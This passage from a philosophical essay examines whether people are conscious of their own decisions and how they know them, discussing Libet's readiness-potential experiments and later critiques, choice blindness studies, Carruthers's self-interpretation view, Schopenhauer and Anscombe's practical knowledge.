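Absent-minded actions seem to pass this test. A man paces around his study while thinking about a lecture. He would stop if he saw a venomous snake in the corner, so his pacing is sensitive to what he knows, and by Bayne's own standard it belongs to him. In a case that Bayne takes from David Armstrong, a lorry driver on a long journey "comes to" and cannot recall the last few miles, though he kept to his lane and presumably stopped at the lights. If neither man was aware of willing what he did, their volitions were unconscious.

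Bayne answers that both men were aware of it in the background. The driver's experience left little trace in his memory, and the pacing man was attending to his lecture. Similarly, a skilled pianist may not notice what each finger is doing, but Bayne thinks she has volitions only about larger units, such as a whole phrase, and is conscious of those volitions.

The pacing man would find it as hard as Augustine's man on the bridge would to confirm this background awareness by examining himself. The treatment of experts has the same fault as Descartes's treatment of walking. If a movement the pianist is unaware of does not count as one she willed, the theory avoids counterexamples only because of how it classifies movements. Bayne could avoid this fault by showing independently that the phrase, not the finger, is the unit her beliefs and plans can affect. That seems quite likely for a pianist,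 who can decide to play a phrase more softly but might stumble if she tried to adjust one finger.

Another argument for unconscious volition relies on David Rosenthal's higher-order account. If a volition is conscious only because the agent has a thought about it, the volition could presumably occur without that thought. Bayne replies that this account is a scientific proposal, not something philosophers can establish by reflecting on the meaning of "conscious". Following Ernest Sosa, he suggests that being conscious of one's conscious state may be like smiling one's smile, since the smile is not a separate object at which the smiling is directed. He adds that the versions of the account closest to current science describe relations among the brain's computations, not thoughts that a person has. These replies weaken the support that Rosenthal's account gives to unconscious volitions, but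 they do not show that such volitions are impossible.

Some psychologists have looked for an unconscious will in the laboratory. In 2008 Henk Aarts, Ruud Custers and Hans Marien flashed words about exertion too briefly for people to read. When pleasant words accompanied them, people later squeezed a handgrip harder. They knew that they were squeezing it, as the experimenters had told them to, but they did not know why they squeezed so hard. The experiment therefore concerns the grounds of an action rather than the presence of an act of will.

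The absent-minded actions are stronger evidence, though perhaps not of unconscious *decisions*. The man in his study never asked himself whether to keep pacing, and the driver was following a route he knew. Both may have acted intentionally without deciding anything, as Mele does when he unlocks his office door. So one could accept unconscious volitions in Bayne's sense, which guide a movement while it happens, and still doubt that anyone settles an open question without noticing.

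### What the clock measures

The most famous evidence for unconscious decisions comes from Libet's clock experiment, which he and his colleagues published in 1983. Participants flexed their wrists while electrodes on the scalp recorded the *readiness potential*, a slow build-up of electrical activity that Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke had described in 1965. In Libet's recordings, it began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, which was about 350 milliseconds before participants reported becoming aware of the decision or urge to move.

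Libet thought that the brain had decided before the person knew. According to Bayne, Rosenthal takes the readiness potential to be a volition, or the basis of one in the brain, and holds that the volition is unconscious at first and becomes conscious a moment later. Mele suggested that the apparent threat to free will disappears once we accept that an intention to act now need not be conscious. If they are right, an act of will can occur about a third of a second before the agent is aware of it, contrary to Descartes. But this is so only if the participants accurately reported when they became aware and the early activity was a decision.

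Later experiments cast serious doubt on the accuracy of the reports. In 2009 William Banks and Eve Isham had people press a button and then played a beep 5, 20, 40 or 60 milliseconds afterwards, so that the press seemed to have happened later than it did. The later the beep, the later people said they had decided. For every delay except the shortest, the average reported time of the decision was after the muscles had begun to move, which cannot be right if the decision caused the movement. In another experiment, people watched their own hand on a video screen. When Banks and Isham delayed the picture by 120 milliseconds, people reported deciding 44 milliseconds later than they did without the delay.

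Banks and Isham concluded that people largely infer when they decided from when they seem to have acted. Their conclusion is only about the timing of decisions. A woman who works out from a parking ticket that she must have reached the shop at noon has not inferred that she went there. Similarly, someone might estimate the time of a decision from a beep even though she knew without inference that she had decided.

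Hakwan Lau, Robert Rogers and Richard Passingham had already shown, in 2007, that events in the brain after a movement can affect when people report having intended it. They applied a magnetic pulse over the pre-supplementary motor area, a region near the top of the brain that helps to prepare movements. The pulse came either as the person acted or 200 milliseconds later. In both conditions, people reported their intention slightly earlier, and their movement slightly later, than they otherwise would have. A pulse that comes after an action cannot change when the person intended it. It may have changed her memory of the intention, or the experience may not have been complete until after she had moved. The experiment does not distinguish these explanations, but on either one, her report does not simply record what the clock showed when she decided.

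In a 2008 study, Masao Matsuhashi and Mark Hallett timed intentions without using Libet's clock. People moved a finger whenever they liked while tones sounded at random. If they were already thinking of moving when a tone came, they had to cancel the movement, and if not, they ignored the tone. Movements therefore seldom followed a tone that came when the person already intended to move. From the resulting gap in the tones recorded before movements, Matsuhashi and Hallett calculated that people could recognise an intention about 1.4 seconds before moving, more than a second earlier than Libet's participants had reported. The readiness potential can begin even earlier in experiments of this kind, so the result does not prove that awareness comes first. But it shows that the measured time of awareness depends heavily on how people are asked about their intentions. A person interrupted by a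 tone may find an intention that she would not yet have noticed by herself. Ockham and Chatton would disagree about whether she had been aware of it before the tone.

### Why an early signal need not be a decision

Even if the reports were accurate, the readiness potential might not be a decision. Libet's instructions used "decision", "urge" and "intention" interchangeably, and Mele has suggested that the early activity might correspond to an urge, which a person can have before deciding. The signal is also too weak to see clearly in one recording, so researchers line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average what came before. Mele objected that this method leaves out every occasion on which similar activity occurred and no movement followed.

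In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene used this selection to explain the build-up itself. In their model, a quantity *x* drifts up and down in the brain, and the person moves when it reaches a threshold. Over a short time Δt, it changes by

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt.

Here *I* is a weak, constant push towards moving, which comes from having agreed to move at some point. The term *kx* is a leak that pulls *x* back as it grows. The remaining term is random noise, where *ξ* is a new random number at each step and *c* sets the strength of the noise. The push alone does not carry *x* to the threshold, so the exact moment of movement depends on the noise. If we line up many runs at the moment of crossing and average the values of *x* before it, the average rises slowly towards the threshold, because *x* must have been climbing just before it crossed. This average looks like a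 readiness potential, but nothing at the start of the rise determined when the person would move.

Schurger and his colleagues tested the model by interrupting people with a click while they waited to move spontaneously and asking them to respond to it as fast as they could. The model predicts that people will respond fastest when random fluctuations have already brought *x* near the threshold. The fastest responses did follow a slow build-up resembling the readiness potential, although nobody could have been preparing for a click that came at random. In 2024 Jake Gavenas and colleagues showed that similar slow build-ups can arise from random fluctuations in simulated networks of neurons.

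If the model is right, the best candidate for the decision to move now is the crossing of the threshold, which comes shortly before the movement and close to when Libet's participants reported awareness. Bayne finds the model convincing and infers that the readiness potential may not correspond to anything in the person's mind. This claim is a little stronger than he needs, since a rising *x* could correspond to a growing inclination, which the person may or may not feel, without being a decision.

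A 2016 experiment supports this more directly. Matthias Schultze-Kraft, John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues trained a computer to detect the readiness potential as it occurred and then turn on a stop light. People who were about to press a pedal could still refrain if the light came on more than about 200 milliseconds before they would have moved. So the build-up, unlike a decision, did not settle that they would move. People can also revoke a decision, but there is no reason to suppose that these people had made one and then revoked it if all that had happened was the sort of build-up that sometimes fades by itself.

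The best evidence on the other side comes from recordings of single neurons. In 2011 Itzhak Fried, Roy Mukamel and Gabriel Kreiman recorded from epilepsy patients who had electrodes in place for medical reasons and who performed Libet's task. From 256 neurons in the supplementary motor area, they could predict an impending decision with more than 80 per cent accuracy 700 milliseconds before the patient reported it. They predicted individual trials, so the result is not a product of averaging. But a decision can be predicted before it has happened. Someone who could see that *x* was high could predict a crossing better than chance, just as a friend who knew the walker's habits could predict that she would go left.

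A spontaneous wrist movement is also a doubtful model of the decisions people care about. The participants had decided to flex their wrists when they agreed to take part, and nothing depended on when they did it. In 2019 Uri Maoz, Gideon Yaffe, Christof Koch and Liad Mudrik asked people to choose between two charities by pressing a key with the left or right hand. In some trials the chosen charity could receive $1,000 and the other nothing. In others each would receive $500 whichever key the person pressed. The usual readiness potential appeared before the choices that made no difference, but was absent or nearly absent before the choices that mattered. If it is missing from important decisions, it cannot be what a decision consists in. Some other early signal might still precede such decisions, however, and the participants did not report when they became aware of deciding.

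In 2025 Jean-Paul Noel and colleagues studied a person with paralysed limbs who had an implant in the primary motor cortex, the area that sends movement commands towards the spinal cord. A computer read the activity there and stimulated the hand muscles, so the researchers could separate the intention to move from the movement that normally follows. Activity in the motor cortex largely coincided with the moment when the participant reported intending to move. Brain activity closely connected with an intention therefore need not come long before awareness of it. However, the study had only one participant, and the motor cortex acts late in the preparation of a movement, so the finding does not rule out an earlier unconscious stage.

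All of these experiments concern when people notice a decision. The participants knew they were deciding, since the experimenters had asked them to, and none denied having done so. To find an unconscious decision rather than a late report, researchers would need a person who settles an open question, acts on the answer in a way that fits her other plans, and sincerely says, when asked, that she has not made up her mind. The distracted walker might be such a person if her companion stopped her two steps into the wood. But if she answered "left" at once, it would be hard to tell whether she had known her decision all along or had just seen which way she was walking.

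## Whether people learn of their decisions by inference

The walker has to infer which path her companion has chosen from what he says and does. According to the inference account, she learns of her own decisions in much the same way, though with more evidence. Aquinas held that the intellect learns of a choice from the choice itself, but he did not say how. If the inference account is correct, no such explanation is needed, because the intellect knows of the choice only through its effects. The nineteenth-century German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer held a version of this view, and Peter Carruthers has defended another this century.

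### Schopenhauer on the will's secrets

Aquinas thought that the will depends on the intellect for its direction. In *The World as Will and Representation*, Schopenhauer reversed this order, treating the will as a person's inner nature and the intellect as a tool that serves it. Chapter 19 of the second volume, which the Cambridge translation calls *On the Primacy of the Will in Self-Consciousness* (2022), opens with the claim that the will in itself is not conscious, because consciousness depends on the intellect. This resembles the intellect-only account, but Schopenhauer used "will" very broadly, to cover desire, fear, joy and grief as well as decisions, and he found as much will in the smallest insect as in a human being.

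In section 55 of the first volume of *The World as Will and Representation*, Schopenhauer argued that the intellect can only prepare a decision. It sets out the considerations on each side as clearly as it can, then waits for the outcome as curiously as if someone else were deciding. Schopenhauer believed that each person has a fixed character, which makes only one decision possible in any given situation. But the intellect knows this character only from the person's past actions, so both options seem open. Similarly, a man who says that a pole that has begun to topple can fall to the left or the right means only that he does not know which way it will fall.

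This argument is about prediction. Even if the walker can't tell in advance which way she will decide to go, it does not follow that she must infer her decision once she has made it. Schopenhauer says that the intellect learns of decisions *a posteriori*, that is, from experience. But people also learn from experience that they have a toothache, without inferring it from evidence.

He comes closer to the inference account when he adds that a resolve becomes certain, even to the person who made it, only through acting on it, and that until then it might be a mere wish. Yet the walker whose companion grabs her arm has decided without acting. She may doubt that she would have gone through with it, but that is different from doubting that she decided, since people also abandon decisions they have really made.

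Schopenhauer calls the intellect a confidant to whom the will does not tell everything, and Chapter 19 gives examples from ordinary life. A man has scruples about a plan and puts off deciding because he does not know whether it is feasible. When he hears that it is, he is astonished to find himself overjoyed, and his intellect learns only then how firmly his will had taken hold of the plan. Another man eagerly signs a contract, begins to find it a burden, and assures himself that he would keep to it even if he were free. When the other party breaks it, he is relieved. Someone may wish for years, without admitting it to himself, that a rich relative would die, and discover the wish from his own shameful joy at the death. Or he may believe that he has refrained from something on moral grounds, until the danger passes and he does it at once, which reveals that he was only afraid.

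Hardly any of these cases concerns a decision, though most people will recognise something of themselves in them. Schopenhauer himself says that the man with the plan has not made one. The contract and the inheritance reveal hidden wishes, and the man who was afraid is wrong about the grounds of his decision but knows what he decided. Schopenhauer comes closest to describing someone who infers his own decision when he remarks that a person who has formed a bold resolution may secretly doubt whether he is in earnest, and may need the deed to convince him. Even this person knows that he has formed the resolution, and doubts only that it will last.

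The examples also assume that the intellect recognises joy and relief as soon as they occur, and Schopenhauer himself counts these as movements of the will. If a man can tell that he is overjoyed without inferring it, his intellect has some access to his will, and Schopenhauer needs to explain why it can notice joy but not a decision. He might say that joy quickens the pulse and anxiety tightens the chest, whereas a decision has no feeling of its own. Carruthers gives a similar reason.

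### Carruthers's argument

In a post on Oxford University Press's blog, Carruthers writes that conscious reflection consists entirely of sensory-like events, such as visual images, memories and inner speech. People interpret these events so quickly and unconsciously that they seem to be aware of the beliefs and decisions behind them. When the walker says to herself "I'll go left", she hears herself as deciding. But on Carruthers's view, her access to her decision is as indirect as her access to her companion's decision would be if the companion said the same words aloud. In an interview with Scientific American, he calls the impression of direct knowledge "the illusion of immediacy".

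Carruthers thinks that people interpret themselves with the same mental capacity that they use to interpret others, which psychologists call *mindreading*. It works better in one's own case only because it has more to work with, since the walker's feelings, images and inner speech are available to her and not to her companion. His argument that nobody ever decides consciously runs roughly as follows:

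- A decision settles what the agent is to do, so that no further reasoning about whether to do it is needed.
- The only conscious events that could be decisions are sensory-like ones, such as the inner sentence "I'll go left".
- Such a sentence leads to action only through further, unconscious steps.
- Therefore, the sentence is not the decision, and the decision is not conscious.

The third premise needs some explanation. If the inner sentence expresses a decision the walker has already made, it comes too late to be that decision. Or it might help to bring a decision about. On hearing it, she believes she has decided to go left. She also wants to do what she has decided, perhaps because she likes to think of herself as someone who sticks to her decisions. This belief and desire together lead her to go left. But the sentence did not settle the matter by itself, because without the desire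 she would still be undecided.

### Objections to the argument

Shepherd (2013), in *The apparent illusion of conscious deciding*, argues that Carruthers fails to show that people never decide consciously. He adopts, for the sake of discussion, Mele's account, on which a person decides by assenting to a plan. Mele describes this assent as a conscious mental action distinct from inner speech. If Mele is right, the second premise is false, because Carruthers has left out this conscious event.

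It is hard to establish by introspection whether such an event occurs. Michotte and Prüm's participants reported something of the kind, but Carruthers can say that they were interpreting the bodily sensations that Wheeler's observers described. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt gives people a beeper and asks what was in their minds when it sounded, and some report a definite thought without any words or images. Carruthers can reply that they too were interpreting themselves, in the instant after the beep. He may be right, but if every report of a wordless thought or decision counts as a fast interpretation, no such report could be evidence against him.

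Whether the first premise is true depends on what we take a decision to settle. A walker who decides over breakfast to go left at a fork still has to remember her decision, recognise the fork and place her feet. Carruthers can allow these steps because none of them reopens the question of whether to go left. But perhaps the steps that follow the inner sentence don't reopen it either. When a judge orders a prisoner to spend a year in jail, the order takes effect only because clerks and warders understand it and are disposed to carry it out, but the judge alone settles the matter. Similarly, if the walker is reliably disposed to do what she tells herself in that tone, her inner sentence might settle whether she goes left.

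Carruthers could reply that people are not so reliable. A smoker who says "I'll stop today" may hear the words, doubt them and light a cigarette, whereas a warder does not usually consider whether to believe the judge. This seems true of the smoker, but it is less obvious that the walker considers anything at the fork, and Carruthers needs his claim to hold for every decision.

Some philosophers would reject the third premise because they deny that a thought exists in a person's head before she puts it into words. On their view, she thinks by producing the words, and she can make a decision this way, just as she can make a promise by saying "I promise". But she might also say "I'll go left" to herself because it is a line from a song, or to hear how the plan sounds. Something besides the words must determine whether she has made a decision, presumably the intention with which she says them,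 and we can then ask how she knows what that intention is.

Even if all the premises are true and decisions are never conscious, it does not follow that people know of their intentions only by observing themselves. Carruthers draws this further conclusion, and Vierkant, in *How Do You Know That You Settled a Question?*, treats it as a challenge to anyone who thinks that forming an intention means settling a question. With her eyes shut, the walker can usually tell whether her arm is bent, although she may be unable to describe any sensation by which she knows, and she does not work it out as an onlooker would. A decision might similarly cause her to believe that she has made it, without being conscious and without any interpretation. This would be rather like Ockham's view, on which a decision causes a perception of itself and thereby a judgement.

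Carruthers tries to exclude this possibility by citing evidence that people misreport their own minds without noticing. He thinks that if people could know their decisions directly, doing so ought to feel different from guessing.

### The shoppers who explained their choices

Much of this evidence goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 article by the American psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their studies, shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. About 40 per cent chose the pair on the far right, and only about 12 per cent chose the one on the far left. When the experimenters asked for reasons, people talked about things like the knit and the workmanship. Nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

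Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no access to the mental processes that produce their choices. They thought that people explain a choice by drawing on common beliefs about what makes things attractive, so an outsider could have given the same explanation. If so, people infer the grounds for their choices. This account doesn't cover how people know that they have chosen, or what they chose, and every shopper in the stocking study knew which pair she had picked. Nisbett and Wilson also allowed that people know their own evaluations and plans better than observers do.

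Even the mistake about grounds may be smaller than it looks. If shoppers tended to examine the stockings from left to right, the last pair may have seemed softer because it came last. A shopper who said she chose it for its softness would then be right about what attracted her and wrong only about why it felt softer. It is also impossible to tell which shoppers were mistaken, since with four identical pairs, about a quarter of them would have chosen the right-hand pair even if position had no effect.

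### Choice blindness

Researchers in Lund, Sweden, found a way to catch people in such a mistake. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, complained that no experimental programme had continued Nisbett and Wilson's famous article. Their method uses a card trick. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a second card hidden behind each photograph to hand over the rejected face instead. The person picked it up and explained why she had chosen it.

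People detected only 46 of the 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time. Even people with unlimited time to choose and dissimilar faces to compare detected at most 27 per cent. When Johansson and colleagues added the swaps that people mentioned in an interview afterwards, the total for the whole experiment was at most 26 per cent. They named the effect *choice blindness*.

Raters who did not know which explanations concerned swapped faces found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between those explanations and the rest. Some explanations were clearly *confabulations*, sincere but false accounts of a decision or the reasons for it. For example, a man who had chosen a blonde woman might say, while holding a photograph of a dark-haired woman, that he chose her for her dark hair. Other explanations fitted only the original choice, as when a man holding the picture of a solemn woman said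 he had chosen her because she smiled. On what Johansson and colleagues call a radical reading, confabulation is normal and truthful reports need a special argument. But the man who mentioned the smile had evidently kept some memory of his real choice.

This seems to be the kind of evidence Carruthers needs. A person holding a photograph of a face interprets herself as having chosen it, gives a reason, and notices nothing odd about how she arrived at the interpretation or the reason. But this conclusion depends on whether people really failed to notice the swaps.

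### Whether people noticed the swaps

Later experiments repeated the basic finding, but their detection rates vary widely. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a computerised version in Singapore in which people detected 16.9 per cent of the swaps at the time. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports rates of 34 per cent for neutral faces and 18 per cent for sad ones, including swaps that people reported only afterwards. The adolescents in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* detected about 10 per cent at the time, but 55 to 58 per cent when the experimenters asked later. Children choosing toys detected 51 to 63 per cent at the time.

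The gap between what the adolescents said at the time and what they said later suggests that people may notice a swap and keep quiet. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews had ruled this out for the original experiment. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, examined this more thoroughly. They had 41 people choose between colour photographs on a computer, and in 8 of 30 trials the computer showed them the photograph they had rejected. They saw it for five seconds before they had to explain their choice. Afterwards the experimenters revealed the trick and asked them, without warning, to pick out the pairs that had involved a swap.

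People objected to 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. Of the 135 swaps that clearly drew no objection, they later identified 115. They wrongly picked out only about 3 per cent of the other pairs, so they were not just guessing. Ten participants never objected, and nine of them said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Others thought they had pressed the wrong key. Participants' pupils also widened when they saw the wrong picture, as pupils do when people are surprised, whether or not they objected.

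These results are less clear for faces. In a second experiment, 23 people chose between black-and-white photographs of women, as in the original study. They objected to about 60 per cent of the swaps, but afterwards identified only 20 of the 68 they had let pass. Their pupils widened even at swaps that they neither mentioned nor identified. Grassi and colleagues take this as a sign of surprise, but a person's brain could register a mismatch without the person noticing it. Identifying a swap later does not quite prove that she noticed it at the time either, because she might remember both the picture she chose and the one she explained, and compare them only then.

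People can also doubt a computer that shows the wrong picture more easily than a card that seems to come straight from where they pointed. So people may notice without saying so, and the original 13 per cent may well be too low. But probably not everyone in the card experiment noticed and kept quiet.

### Forgetting what one chose

If many people really did not notice, they were wrong about the *content* of a past choice, since they believed they had chosen one face when they had chosen the other. This does not show that they were wrong when they chose. The walker might decide on the left-hand path and then, before she sets off, put on a blindfold for a game. Her companion turns her round, and when she takes off the blindfold she mistakes the right-hand path for the one she chose. She knew her decision when she made it, but later failed to recognise the path.

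The participants could have failed to recognise a face in the same way. People are poor at recognising unfamiliar faces, and Grassi's two experiments support the idea that this matters, since people later identified 84 per cent of the swapped colour photographs but only 43 per cent of the swapped faces. In the original experiment, however, people detected swaps between dissimilar faces no more often than swaps between similar ones. Johansson and colleagues find it hard to imagine how anyone could confuse the dissimilar faces.

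A person who points at a woman in a photograph and thinks "that one" has made a definite choice, even if she hasn't noted whether the woman wore earrings. If a card then arrives from the place where she pointed, she has very good evidence that it is the card she chose, and she would have to suspect a conjuring trick to reject it. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) reports something like the reverse effect. People rejected the outcome they had wanted, often with great confidence, when they had reached it through the wrong movement. In that experiment, at least, they seem to have relied more on what they had done than on the face they saw.

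Some participants may also have changed their minds. In both the Singapore experiment and Grassi's, people were more likely to report a swap if they had felt sure of their choice. Someone who had found the two faces almost equally attractive might look at the one she had rejected, decide that she liked it, and describe what she now liked about it. Her description would fit her new preference but give a false account of her original choice.

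People who didn't remember their reasons invented some, and the invented reasons seemed as convincing as the others to the raters and presumably to the people themselves. So the walker's confidence that she chose the wood for its shade is still not good evidence that she did. But choice blindness experiments test what people say about a choice after they have made it, and people can make inferences about a past choice even if they were directly aware of it at the time.

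### Whether people know what mattered to them

If people always reconstructed their reasons from common beliefs, they should be no better than outsiders at saying what influenced them. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested this with choices for which the right answer could be calculated. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent. A table described both homes on nine features, such as size and the quality of the kitchen. In the simplest model of such choices, a person gives each home the value

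V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉,

where each *x* says how good the home is in one respect and each *w* is the weight she gives to that feature. She then chooses the home with the higher value. Someone with a weight of 0.75 for size and 0.2 for the kitchen will usually take a large home with a bad kitchen over a small one with a good kitchen.

Many people use a shortcut instead. They may consider only one feature, count every feature they care about equally, or note only which home is better in each respect, not by how much. Morris and colleagues worked out which weights and method best fitted each person's choices. The full model fitted best for only 40 per cent of people. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone used it, which probably made people's reports look less accurate than they were.

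After making their choices, the participants said how much they had cared about each feature. The average correlation between these reports and the calculated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, where 1 would be a perfect match. It was 0.57 in a study of films, in which people had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen. About half of those choosing homes had considered only one feature, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the correlations only to 0.75 and 0.82. People were worse at describing their method of choosing, which between 35 and 47 per cent described entirely correctly, compared with about 17 per cent expected by chance.

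The results surprised researchers who study decision-making. Morris and colleagues described the homes experiment to 147 of them and asked them to predict the correlation. Their average prediction was 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher. Researchers have since run similar experiments on language models.

The inference account could explain this accuracy, because people might look back over their choices and notice that they had always taken the larger home. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to someone else, who was paid for guessing the weights correctly. These observers did fairly well, but their correlations were lower than the choosers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The choosers therefore seem to have *privileged access*, a way of knowing their own states that an outside observer with the same behavioural evidence lacks.

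They might instead have relied on what they knew about their own tastes before the experiment. But people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate about themselves, and observers similar to the chooser in age and background were no better at guessing. Both findings make this explanation less likely, but neither rules it out.

The results are strong evidence against the idea that people know their grounds only by watching what they do and applying common beliefs. They are much weaker evidence against Carruthers's view, because he never said that the walker and her companion have the same evidence. A person comparing two homes may say to herself "not with that kitchen" or feel slight disgust at the traffic. An observer who sees only her choices misses this, so Carruthers would also expect her to do better than the observer. To test his view, researchers would need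 to give observers a record of the chooser's inner speech and feelings, and nobody knows how to make a complete one.

The conditions of the experiment also favoured self-knowledge. The tables listed every feature that could matter, and participants were told at the start to pay attention to how they chose. In Nisbett and Wilson's shop, no shopper would have thought to look for the influence on their choice. Both findings can be correct, because people may be good at reporting which of the considerations in front of them they took into account but bad at detecting influences they never considered.

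### Mistakes about whether one has decided

The shoppers were wrong about why they chose, and the people with swapped photographs were wrong about what they had just chosen, but both groups were right that they had made a choice. Carruthers looks for mistakes about whether one has made a choice at all in people whose surgeons cut the fibres joining the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy.

In a split-brain patient, a word flashed to the left of the point he is looking at reaches only the right half of the brain, which in most people cannot speak. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga showed one such patient the word "walk" in this way, and the patient stood up and started to leave. When Gazzaniga asked where he was going, he said he was going to get a Coke. The left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, had no information about the word. He apparently believed he had stood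 up because he had decided to get a drink, although he had made no such decision. He did not seem to be guessing, and Carruthers infers that ordinary knowledge of decisions may be no more direct than his, even though it feels direct.

The case shows that a person can't always tell, from how it feels, whether he knows his decision or is making it up. It is weaker evidence about how people with intact brains know their decisions. After certain kinds of brain damage, people who have gone blind insist that they can see, and describe things in the room that are not there, but this doesn't show that sighted people only guess what is in front of them. Similarly, the surgery cut whatever connection might have let the patient report the source of his movement, so it is not surprising that he had to invent an explanation.

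The patient may still have been right about what he was going to do. He may have decided to get a Coke after he had stood up and someone asked him where he was going. In that case his answer didn't explain why he stood up, but it was a true statement of his plan, and he needed no evidence to make it.

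## Knowing a decision by making it

Philosophers who appeal to practical knowledge think that an agent ordinarily knows her decisions by making them, without having to detect them. On Ockham's account of inner perception and Carruthers's account of self-interpretation, the knowledge comes after the decision. The walker settles on the left-hand path and then detects that she has done so.

### Knowledge without observation

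The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave this idea its modern form in her short 1957 book *Intention*. She noticed that when we ask people for their reasons for doing something, the question does not apply if they answer "I didn't know I was." If a man sawing a plank does not know that it is Smith's, he is intentionally sawing a plank but not intentionally sawing Smith's plank, although he makes only one set of movements. Anscombe concluded that people know what they are doing under the descriptions that make it intentional.

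Anscombe also held that agents know their intentional actions without observation. According to *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge 'without Observation'*, this category came from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who applied it to people's knowledge of how their limbs are arranged, and Anscombe extended it to intention. But people also know of some involuntary movements this way. Someone falling asleep can tell without looking that her leg has jerked, though not what made it jerk. Someone who jumps at a face at the window knows both that he jumped and what made him jump. Neither of them decided to move, so practical knowledge must involve more than a lack of observation.

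Anscombe gave the example of a man who goes round a town buying the things on his shopping list, while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Both lists might say "butter" when the basket contains margarine. The detective has then made a mistake in his record and should correct it. The shopper's mistake is in his performance, and he would be foolish to cross out "butter" and write "margarine". As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the shopper's list is Anscombe's model of practical thought, and the detective's list is her model of "speculative" thought, which has to fit what is already there.

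Anscombe used a phrase from Aquinas to describe practical knowledge: "the cause of what it understands". The companion's knowledge that the walker is going left derives from her going left, but the walker's own knowledge does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* explains that Anscombe meant that the walker's knowledge is essential to the action, as part of what makes the movement an intentional walk to the left and not a stumble in that direction. She did not mean that the knowledge comes first and makes the legs move.

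Aquinas did not explain how the intellect receives anything from an act of the will. Anscombe was mainly writing about actions, but if her idea also applies to decisions, Aquinas may not have needed to explain this, because the walker does not receive her knowledge from the decision.

### Knowing an action and knowing a decision

Suppose someone has switched the signs at the fork, so that the path the walker takes leads to a quarry. She says "I'm walking to the wood", but she is wrong. Eylem Ozaltun quotes the philosopher John McDowell, who insists that an agent has knowledge of this kind only if what she says is happening is in fact happening. The walker therefore does not know that she is walking to the wood, but she does know that she decided to walk there.

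Her mistake comes from a false belief about the signs, so it is not a mistake of performance in Anscombe's sense. She would have made a mistake of performance if she had known which path was which, meant to go left, and absent-mindedly turned right.

People can also know what they have decided to do without knowing that they are doing it, even when the action is going well. Donald Davidson imagined a man who presses hard as he writes, hoping to make ten carbon copies, but cannot tell whether he is succeeding. If he is, Davidson thought, he is making ten copies intentionally without knowing it. Presumably he has no doubt that he decided to make ten.

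So knowing what she is doing requires the walker to be right about what is happening outside her mind, while knowing what she has decided only requires her to be right about which question she has settled and how.

The philosopher Paul Grice objected that if people could know what they will do just by deciding to do it, a decision would be a case of "licensed wishful thinking". He thought that people infer what they will do from the state of their will and what they know about their abilities. The philosopher Sarah Paul has defended a similar view. Kieran Setiya replies that know-how can entitle a person to a belief about what they will do without prior evidence. Someone who decides to walk down a path knows how to do it, whereas a man who talks himself into believing that he can leap a chasm may not.

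If Grice is right, the walker reasons from her decision, so she must already know what she has decided, and Grice needs another explanation of how she knows it. His charge of wishful thinking also has less force against the claim that she has decided, because nothing that happens later on the path can make that claim false.

### Certainty that comes from deciding

Hampshire and Hart (1958), in *Decision, Intention and Certainty*, distinguished two ways in which a person can be certain about his future conduct. A man boarding a ferry may be certain that he will be seasick because he always is, and his wife can be certain of it on the same evidence. The walker becomes certain that she will go left by thinking about reasons for going left, such as the shade. The shade is not evidence that she will walk in it, or at least she does not treat it as evidence. Her uncertainty about what she will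 do ends when she decides, even though she has not discovered any new facts about herself. (Whether evidence could have told her beforehand is a separate question.)

Hampshire and Hart thought that deciding and this kind of certainty were necessarily connected. If a man says he has decided to resign but has no idea whether he will even try, we would suspect that he is still making up his mind.

Deciding to do something does not always make a person certain that he will do it. A forgetful man can decide to post his bills on the way to work without being at all certain that he will post them. Some philosophers answer that he intends only to try, but he may forget to try as well. Setiya suggests that forming an intention makes a person more confident that he will act than he would otherwise be. This is plausible, but it gives up the claim that he is certain.

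It seems better to say that the forgetful man is certain of what he is *to* do. He has decided whether to post the bills and doubts only whether he will remember. This version of the claim is about his decision, and it keeps the most convincing part of Hampshire and Hart's view, that someone who has just decided does not have to wait for evidence of what she decided.

### Answering one question by answering another

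Gareth Evans, another British philosopher, observed in 1982 that if someone asked him whether he *thought* there would be a third world war, he would consider the same facts as if the question were whether there *would* be one. Philosophers say that the question about his mind is *transparent* to the question about the world. The walker can use a similar method:

1. Her companion asks, "Which way do you intend to go?"
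2. She asks herself, "Which way shall I go?"
3. She thinks about the paths, not about her own mind, and settles on the left.
4. She answers, "I intend to go left."

Philosophers who discuss this method disagree about what settles the question in the third step and what entitles her to give the answer in the fourth.

Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), holds that the walker settles the question by considering her reasons. Once she concludes what to do, she needs no further step to form the intention, and she does not infer that she has it. Moran thinks someone who could only discover her intentions, however reliably, would be alienated from them. If a therapist convinced the walker that she intended to go right to avoid an old friend, she might believe him and still be unable to announce "I'm going right" as her own decision.

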